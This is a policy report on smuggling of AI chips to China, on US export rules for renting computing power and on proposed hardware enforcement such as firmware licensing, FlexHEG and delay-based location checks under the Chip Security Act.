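Most of this discrepancy arises because China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they go next. If a Taiwanese server travels to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, and China records an import from Taiwan. The 75-fold gap therefore shows that many servers reach China through other countries, which is legal for ordinary servers. The customs code covers both ordinary and AI servers, so the gap alone does not show how many contained restricted chips.

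The price evidence is stronger. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000. That is about the price of an eight-chip AI server and far more than the price of an ordinary one. The average rose steeply in 2026 and passed that of servers shipped to the United States. The researchers put the value of the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more for 2026.

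The average price per unit can still mislead if customs officials sometimes record a whole rack of ordinary servers as one unit, because the price will then look like that of an AI server. China's figures for Taiwanese servers may also include some licensed H200s, although these should arrive through the United States, not Malaysia. Smuggled servers could appear in Chinese customs records because the export ban is American, and Chinese buyers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs until Beijing began restricting Nvidia imports.

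Converting all the estimates into electric power makes them easier to compare. The conversions below assume a price of $50,000 and 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip. The 2024 figure uses only 1.4 kilowatts because most chips then were of the H100's generation or older.

| Estimate | Period | Evidence | Published figure | Rough power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, median | 2024 | Press reports and other indirect evidence | 140,000 chips | 0.2 GW |
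| Nanos and colleagues, trade data | 2026 | Customs values and unit prices | at least $11 billion | 0.3 to 0.4 GW |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | Up to late 2026 | Shipments compared with known data centres | more than 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS covered one year and the SemiAnalysis total appears to cover several. Three years at the 2024 median would come to 0.6 gigawatts, so smuggling would have to have grown a good deal to reach SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts. Trade data suggest it did, but they account for less than a third of that total. Nanos and colleagues add that many chips are re-exported from the United States, which they believe is the largest source. It now seems well supported that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled. A million or more is possible, but that figure depends on trusting SemiAnalysis's unpublished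 data.

Even the lower figures are large compared with Chinese chip output. The trade data imply about 220,000 chips in 2026. If half were H100-class and half Blackwells, they would have the computing power of about 360,000 H100s, or two-fifths of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

### What BIS can inspect

BIS has few people to look for these chips. The CNAS report found in 2025 that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027. If that includes the $215 million increase that industry representatives supported in April, the present budget is about $235 million. That would be less than half of what one Southeast Asian company allegedly spent in three weeks on servers that went to China.

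More money would not solve everything. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS knows from licence applications and export filings how many chips a company has received over time, but usually not which chips it still has. Only a small group of pre-approved data centres must keep inventory logs for the government and report twice a year. Without such a log, an inspector can count the machines in a building but can't tell which are missing.

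Of the existing methods, Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but too expensive for routine use, and paperwork checks as weak because documents are easy to forge. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, paid by exporters. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. A company that had already sent its servers to China would struggle to comply, even if it had convincing replicas of them. Another proposal is to check a chip's location remotely, which the chip itself would have to support.

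Some senators partly blame the bureau's leadership. Warren told the December hearing that the Commerce Department had reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. The committee chairman, Tim Scott, said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to testify in open session.

### Why renting was largely lawful

A Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. It sends its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, trains a model there and downloads the result. American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, but the chips stay in Malaysia, and BIS had long treated the use of somebody else's computer as a service rather than an export of it.

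Since late 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to buy restricted chips anywhere in the world, so ByteDance could not buy H100s for its own building in Malaysia without one. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to ByteDance. An exporter still needed a licence if it knew that the chips would support certain military or weapons projects. For ordinary commercial AI, renting gave a Chinese developer most of the benefits of owning the chips.

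The Biden administration had tried to control this market by restricting where data centres could go. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights (learned parameters) of some advanced AI models. Close allies got broad exemptions, but most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

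Chip companies and several foreign governments objected. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It then left the rule in the regulations for 18 months without replacing it. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, describe the confusion that followed. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Exporters also asked whether Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences, since the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. On 31 May BIS confirmed that they did.

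### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule on remote access formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened the controls on foundries and brought large rentals of computing power under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

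The rule still controls chips and not the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers restricted chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This applies wherever the data centre is. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, which for Nvidia's chips comes to:

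- H100 or H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips
- H20: 12,000,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 5,070 chips

The limit is high enough for a university group or a start-up but too low for a leading AI developer. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model. Only 758 are now allowed without a licence, and with that many the same run would have taken 2.7 times as long.

Operators cannot stay under the limit by dividing one cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Operators who import chips for a Japanese customer also need a licence to rent them to a Chinese one later, because the rules cover changes of use after export. This applies even if the current owner took no part in the original sale.

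The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see on shopping sites and social media. BIS says these systems pose less of a threat to national security. They are also a major business for ByteDance and Alibaba, so the exemption spares much ordinary trade. But the same chips can train a language model at night. An inspector who finds 5,000 H100s assigned to video recommendations would need usage records to know whether they were used for anything else.

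Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to companies that need Nvidia's next generation of chips but a minor concern for any that plan to sell their business. The law firm also warns that the rule's position on the legality of earlier rentals is "contestable", so operators who thought they had followed the law may face penalties for rentals before November.

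A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. The exemption covers only this licence, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent more than 758 of that data centre's H100s to a Chinese company.

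BIS can add other countries to the list. It says it may also impose import restrictions on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or lower those countries' standing in the export control system.

### Early effects and remaining gaps

The market reacted within two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report from the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers there who had already ordered from Dell or Supermicro reportedly learned that their servers would not arrive. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. These are early press reports, and some of the disruption may pass once BIS starts granting licences. It is unclear how quickly BIS can process the applications,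 since it already needed eight extra months for those from chip designers.

Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang promised to share information with the government. Other companies can press for changes until the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of the comments.

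Chinese developers that lose access to rented chips have few good substitutes. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, and Nvidia has stopped shipping even the H200s that the US government approved. Some developers may obtain licences for their existing rentals. Others will be willing to pay more for smuggled chips, so limiting rentals could increase smuggling unless enforcement also improves.

The count also treats each operator's network separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers without any of them exceeding the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model this way, since the chips must constantly exchange results. But it could use a finished model to answer users' questions, because each cluster can run its own copy.

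A larger gap lies inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The November rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not apply to a chip that an American supplier delivers to Virginia. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled hardware and could let it regulate access even when no chip crosses a border.

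## Signed firmware and licence keys

Export law can punish people who smuggle AI chips, but it cannot stop the chips from working once they arrive. The chips' maker might be able to stop them, because they cannot start without firmware and the maker decides which firmware they will accept. Nvidia has restricted the firmware on its graphics cards in this way since 2014, for commercial reasons. Several researchers now propose using the same control to enforce export rules, with chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission to run.

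### How a chip checks its firmware

Firmware signing uses the maker's secret key and a matching public key, which the maker fixes in the chip, either in the circuit itself or in microscopic fuses that the factory blows once. What the maker signs is a short digital fingerprint of the firmware file, called a hash. Each time the chip starts, it goes through these steps:

1. The chip runs a small program that the factory stored in it permanently.
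2. This program loads the firmware and computes its hash.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature against the hash. Changing a single character of the firmware changes the hash, so an altered file fails the check.
4. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs. If not, the chip does not start, or starts with some of its functions switched off.

A signature does not expire, so this check would still accept an old version with a known security hole. Makers add rollback protection, a counter in the chip that records the lowest acceptable version number and can only go up. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has both signature checks and rollback protection (Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, 2024). But the counter goes up only when the owner installs an update, so an owner who never updates can exploit a flawed version for as long as the chip lasts.

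### What signing lets a maker withhold

Nouveau is a volunteer project that writes an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia's graphics cards and used to write its own firmware as well. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Nvidia engineer Ritger (2014) told the project that some functions of new cards would work only with firmware signed by Nvidia. Ritger expected the list to grow and suspected the decision would be unpopular.

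The volunteers now had to wait for Nvidia to give them signed files. By late 2016 they had been waiting "for years", according to Nouveau's *Status Report*. Without the power-management firmware they could not control a card's fans, so they could not raise its clock speed. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* explained that the cards stayed at the speed set at start-up, which is usually very low. For the next generation of cards, Nvidia released the graphics firmware about a year after launch, and Nouveau still lacked the power-management firmware in 2017.

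Nvidia has since become more helpful while keeping control. In May 2022 it published the source code of part of its Linux driver, but it had moved the "secrets" into signed firmware, according to a Red Hat developer's slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference. That firmware lets the volunteers' driver, Nouveau, control clock speeds on cards from 2018 onwards. Nouveau's *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs* still lists no such control for most Nvidia cards launched between late 2014 and 2017.

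Nvidia slowed these cards down by withholding a file, without having to disable anything. Owners could still get full speed with Nvidia's own driver, so they lost only their choice of software. A government that could direct Nvidia's signing could also deny a foreign data centre the use of the hardware itself.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards. Mining means computing huge numbers of hashes, and a card's hash rate determines how much it earns. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half, while games would run at full speed. Nvidia also launched a separate range of cards for miners, so the limit helped it divide the market as well as supply gamers.

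Nvidia said that users could not remove the limit because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. The card went on sale on 25 February. About two weeks later, Nvidia released a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code. The cards accepted it because Nvidia's signature was genuine, as Smith explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and the file had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux, and because some other checks still worked.

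In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made cards of three more models, under the label "Lite Hash Rate". According to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, cards that people had already bought kept their full speed.

The limit lasted about a year after that. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that the mining company NiceHash announced software on 7 May 2022 that removed the limit completely from some cards. In a reporter's test for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the software raised the hash rate of an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 million hashes a second to almost 110 million. A newer version of the limit, used on two models, lasted a little longer, until NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90%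 LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

Nvidia apparently abandoned the mining limiter in October 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the company's latest driver had removed the limit, though the release notes didn't mention it, and a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the change. By then Ethereum had stopped using mining, and the cards could not earn a profit with or without the limit.

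A lock on AI chips would attract more determined attackers. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, so the limit cost its owner roughly $2.50 a day. A smuggled H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars and would be nearly worthless if it did not run. State laboratories could be among those trying to unlock it.

On the other hand, Nvidia's task was technically difficult, because its driver had to detect one kind of calculation without affecting any other. Petrie argues that a lock which only turns a chip on or off would be simpler to build. Nvidia also could not inspect gamers' computers or punish gamers who bypassed the lock. A company with thousands of AI chips can be located and usually wants to buy the next generation, so a regulator can ask it for proof that its chips run the right firmware.

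The accidental driver release is probably the best guide to what would happen under a state-backed scheme, because such a scheme would also depend on a company's engineers never signing the wrong file, and legal penalties do not prevent honest mistakes. NiceHash's defeat of the limit is harder to generalise from, but it suggests that a limit built mainly in software holds for about a year against people with a modest financial motive.

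### Software keys and lithography machines

US export law already covers some digital locks, including the keys that renew time-limited licences for chip-design software. In its December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that a key that gives access to software or renews an existing licence falls under the same control as the software. This part of the rule took effect immediately.

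If a Chinese chip designer installed a controlled design program before the United States restricted it, a ban on new deliveries would have no immediate effect. But when the program's licence key expires, the vendor needs an export licence to send another, even if the key is only a line of text in an e-mail. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called this rule a clarification. The rule adds no programs to the controlled list and doesn't affect pirated copies that run without a key.

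The rule also covers keys for hardware and classifies them with the related software, so a file that switched on a restricted AI chip would presumably need its own export licence. BIS would then have part of the legal basis for a licensing scheme before any chip supports one.

There is little public evidence that lithography machines can be controlled remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely shut down the EUV machines in TSMC's factories if China invaded Taiwan, and that the company had reassured Dutch officials about this. The report relied on unnamed sources and concerned EUV machines, which ASML has never sold to China. ASML's known power over its DUV machines in China comes from withholding parts and maintenance, which takes longer to have an effect. A remote shutdown might also fail during an invasion, because soldiers who seized a factory could cut its network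 connection before the signal arrived.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

Anyone holding a smuggled AI chip could block an "off" signal in the same way. Under proposals for AI chips, a chip would therefore work only while it has a valid licence, and a regulator would turn it off by not renewing the licence.

Petrie's 2024 design does this with firmware alone. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The 10¹⁵ cycles in Petrie's example would last just under a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the H100's speed. The firmware checks the signature and the chip's name, and checks that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, so the owner cannot use the same licence twice, and starts counting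 down. At zero the chip halts until it receives another licence. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request licences by e-mail and load them by hand.

Storing the record takes permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence uses up one, a five-year working life allows one licence every 18 days. Licences would then have to last at least that long, so the regulator might wait more than two weeks for a chip to stop.

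Petrie estimated that a chip maker could develop a robust version in about six months and deploy it within a year. But this design has the same weakness as the mining limiter. If the maker ever signed firmware without the licence check, any chip that accepted it could run without licences indefinitely.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the check out of the firmware and into thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as an adding circuit or a switch that routes data, and stops it when the block's allowance runs out. To get a new licence, the block generates a random number and sends it to the regulator to sign, then checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. An old licence won't work because its signature is for a different number, and the chip holds no secret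 key for a thief to extract. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control, and then do the same to every other chip.

The blocks would take up little room. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and accounts for most of a block. On an H100, with its 80 billion transistors:

- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
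- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This is the blocks' share of the chip's transistors. It equals their share of the area if they are as dense as the rest of the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Even blocks three times as large would take up only 1.5% of the chip. A lack of space is therefore unlikely to prevent a chip maker from adopting the design.

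### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed case

A licence that only turns a chip on or off cannot treat a hospital's model differently from a weapons laboratory's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, FlexHEG, that could apply different rules to different work. It adds a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, where it has access to the data and instructions going in and out.

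The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the chip has done. A developer could prove, for example, that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a check on the chip's location. To keep the rules current, it could block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months.

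A sealed case would protect both processors. If someone tried to open it, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the secret keys inside and could also blow fuses to ruin the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, proposes keeping the case and the guarantee processor independent, partly so that different parties can design and make them.

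FlexHEG concentrates its defences in one place, while Petrie's security blocks are spread over the chip. Ansari thinks a single enclosure is easier to strengthen but creates a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data passed through another processor. The processor also cannot detect whether someone using a model to search a program for security flaws plans to repair them or exploit them.

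### How ready the designs are

Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware in April 2026. Those closest to the proposals above came out as follows:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls on hardware | Deployable now |
| Licensing built on the security features of current chips | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Licensing that can withstand attacks by a state | Needs research and development |
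| Off-switches built into the hardware | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Remote disabling of chips | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

"Needs research and development" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that on-chip controls would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Counting from the date of the ratings, that would put widespread use between late 2031 and spring 2034.

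Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic. They think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both estimates could be right, because a tested design can still be years from widespread use. Fitting it to existing chips would, however, avoid the wait for a new generation. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions might be less secure.

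How secure a chip has to be depends on who attacks it. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid licence fees to look for software flaws, which existing protections can mostly prevent. A well-funded criminal group could attack individual chips physically. A state could take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. It would do better to plant a weakness in every chip during design or manufacture. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, which inspectors can look for, instead of trying to make tampering impossible.

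Plans for international AI agreements already depend on these mechanisms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such plans. Four include kill switches and three include licensing through firmware; one of these plans includes both. The time to develop the mechanisms may be limited, because governments can impose a design on the whole industry only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari warns that development could take about as long as that concentration lasts.

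### Objections and replies

A government that can switch off chips abroad could use that power in a trade dispute, or against a company it dislikes. Ansari calls this the main obstacle to remote disabling, since countries that import chips will not want to depend on a foreign government's permission to run them. Petrie and colleagues reply that a licence could require the signatures of several governments. Chips could also keep a basic set of permissions that nobody can revoke, such as permission to run approved models or to work in small clusters. A third option is to use FlexHEG only to verify what chips do, without the power to stop them.

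These answers work better for a treaty between rivals than for American export controls. The United States wants to be able to deny chips to Chinese buyers, and would lose that ability if China had to agree. Sharing the power with allies such as Japan and the Netherlands would restrain the United States somewhat but do little to reassure China. Ansari found that nobody had yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

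The signing key is also a single point of failure. Someone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. A network failure could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the key in several countries, requiring several parties to cooperate to use it, and giving each batch of chips a different key. If a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, a stolen key could be used to license only 50,000 of them. For network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback.

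Some of these remedies have drawbacks. A longer licence protects honest owners from network failures but also gives smugglers more time before their chips stop. Petrie's design builds the public key into the chip's wiring so that nobody can replace it, including the maker if the matching private key is stolen. Unless designers add a way to retire a key, the stolen one would keep working for the life of the batch. Petrie also puts several kinds of security block in each chip, which would help if each kind relied on a separate key.

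Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip with a known lock has hidden ones. Beijing has already made that accusation about the H20. Aarne and Petrie (2025) take such suspicions seriously in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, citing speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They suggest designs that anyone can examine, or designs that rival countries develop together and justify to each other line by line. Countries that could not cooperate that closely could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

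Even if a chip's design is sound, the factory could secretly build something else, so Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors to take random chips apart. If 1,000 chips were compromised, inspectors who examined one chip in every thousand would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Examining three in every thousand would raise that to about 95%. These measures could reassure governments that want an agreement. They are less likely to help Nvidia in China, where the government has its own reasons for preferring Huawei's chips.

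Chips already in use are the hardest problem for enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 4.5 million cannot be traced to a particular company. New security circuits would not affect any of these chips. Firmware licensing could reach some, and Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty and of permission to buy more chips. That would put pressure on a cloud company waiting for Nvidia's next generation, but not on a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose, buys through intermediaries and would keep the old firmware. Scher and Thiergart's plan to fit FlexHEG to existing chips has a similar gap, because someone must first find the chips and get permission to work on them.

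## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A less drastic proposal would leave an exported chip running and only check that it is still where its buyer said it would be. A computer at a known location would send the chip an identification request over the internet and time the reply. The Chip Security Act, part of the defence bill before Congress, would require exporters to show that their AI chips have not gone to China. It lists this timing check as one of several ways to do so.

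### How a delay limits distance

The method relies on "landmark" servers, computers that the verifier trusts and whose location it knows. A check takes three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

This is ordinary attestation with a clock added. The elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

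greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of one millisecond:

- light in a vacuum: 300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km
- light in optical fibre: 200,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 100 km

Most internet traffic travels through fibre, so 100 km is the realistic limit. But some links are faster than fibre, so a verifier who suspects cheating should rely only on the 150 km limit.

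The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables seldom run straight and both the network equipment and the signing take time. A quick answer proves that the chip is near the server, but a nearby chip can also answer slowly. The server can repeat the check and use the fastest answer to reduce the effect of congestion.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Malaysia. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland is farther, so the chip cannot be in either. Ruling out China is harder for chips in Vietnam, because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a server in the city within about 0.9 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign its reply.

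Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 310 km apart. If servers in both cities get an answer from the chip in 1.5 milliseconds, it must be within 225 km of each. The circles around the two cities overlap in an area about a fifth the size of either circle, and a third server to one side would shrink that area further.

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

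### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Researchers have demonstrated a timing check on Nvidia's H100. Instead of installing their own servers as landmarks, they used Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's computers. Transformer gave no figure for accuracy, and Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". The demonstration shows that a chip already on the market can take part in such a check, but not how precisely the check can locate the chip or how well it would withstand an owner trying to cheat.

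In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips. The company also confirmed that it was developing a location check based on the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald report that the check was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. A smuggler has no reason to install optional software, but if BIS made the check a condition of export, a chip that never responded would attract attention.

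The check would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald repeat an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favours such checks. Under that estimate, the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, and landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the higher server cost comes to about 60 cents a chip each year when spread over the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips in the world. The estimate leaves out the cost of investigating chips that fail the check, but even if it were several times too low, the cost would still be small next to the price of a chip.

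### What the check misses

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected to a network. The check therefore cannot locate a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse, where much of the alleged smuggling happens. A chip that does not respond may be in storage, broken, cut off from the internet or in China. The verifier has to know which chips should respond, from where and by what date, and then ask the owner about any that don't.

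A determined state could also falsify the result. Avellar and Grunewald describe three general weaknesses. An attacker can hide a chip's location by delaying its answer, although the delay also makes the chip fail the check. An attacker with an unusually fast connection can make a chip seem nearer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. An attacker who controls a landmark server can invent the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering every chip at a specific site and placing many landmark servers near the countries where diversion is most likely. A state might also extract a chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else, but it would have to repeat that work for each chip.

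The check would be harder for smugglers to fool than a visual inspection, because non-working replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case have no secret key and could not sign an answer.

A location check would identify missing chips and their last buyer, perhaps within weeks, but it wouldn't recover the chips or stop them working. The buyer might also no longer exist by then. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers often buy through a shell company that disappears once the chips have gone to China. The check would do more to deter a large data-centre company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. It could also stop a shell company from placing a second order.

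### Comparison with inspections and other methods

For IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald rated six ways to check where chips are, all of which they think governments or companies could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
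| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based check | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The delay-based check is the only method they rate as both highly effective and not invasive. The effectiveness rating seems generous for a method that nobody has tested at scale against dishonest owners, and the check can work only on chips that are already running.

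Video costs less than a visit but is easier to fake. A company could stage the scene or replace the live feed with AI-generated video. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can also film one another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in sealed housings to monitor stored material.

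Random return requests work well for chips that are switched off. An inspector picks serial numbers and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and has secretly sent 1,000 of them to China. A request for 30 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing. If the company has sent only 100, the chance falls to 26%.

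The requests would add little to the work of a data centre. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, the company with 10,000 chips already replaces about 45 a year. The government would bear the method's main costs, since it would need a register of owners, secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip. The deadline has to be short because a smuggler might be able to fly a chip back to meet it.

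Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods. Delay-based checks would run all the time, a suspicious result would lead to a video inspection, and inspectors would visit only the riskiest sites. They warn against relying on routine visits, citing the nuclear inspectors who missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because they focused on the sites Iraq had declared.

### The Chip Security Act

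Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The original bill required exported AI chips to have some form of location verification within 180 days of enactment. In return, foreign buyers might get larger shipments with less paperwork, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

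In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. Huizenga then drafted an amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), to attach the act to that year's defence bill, but the act did not become law. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By July, senators planned to include it in their own defence bill, according to a news item republished in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

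The act is now in the House's final version of the defence bill, which was still awaiting a vote on 9 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass it within days.

Huizenga set out the provisions in detail in June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed some of them since. Under that text, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to China or another country of concern. It can be any of the following:

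- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce trusts, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- a delay-based check using landmark servers and secure software or firmware;
- another method, or a combination, that Commerce considers convincing.

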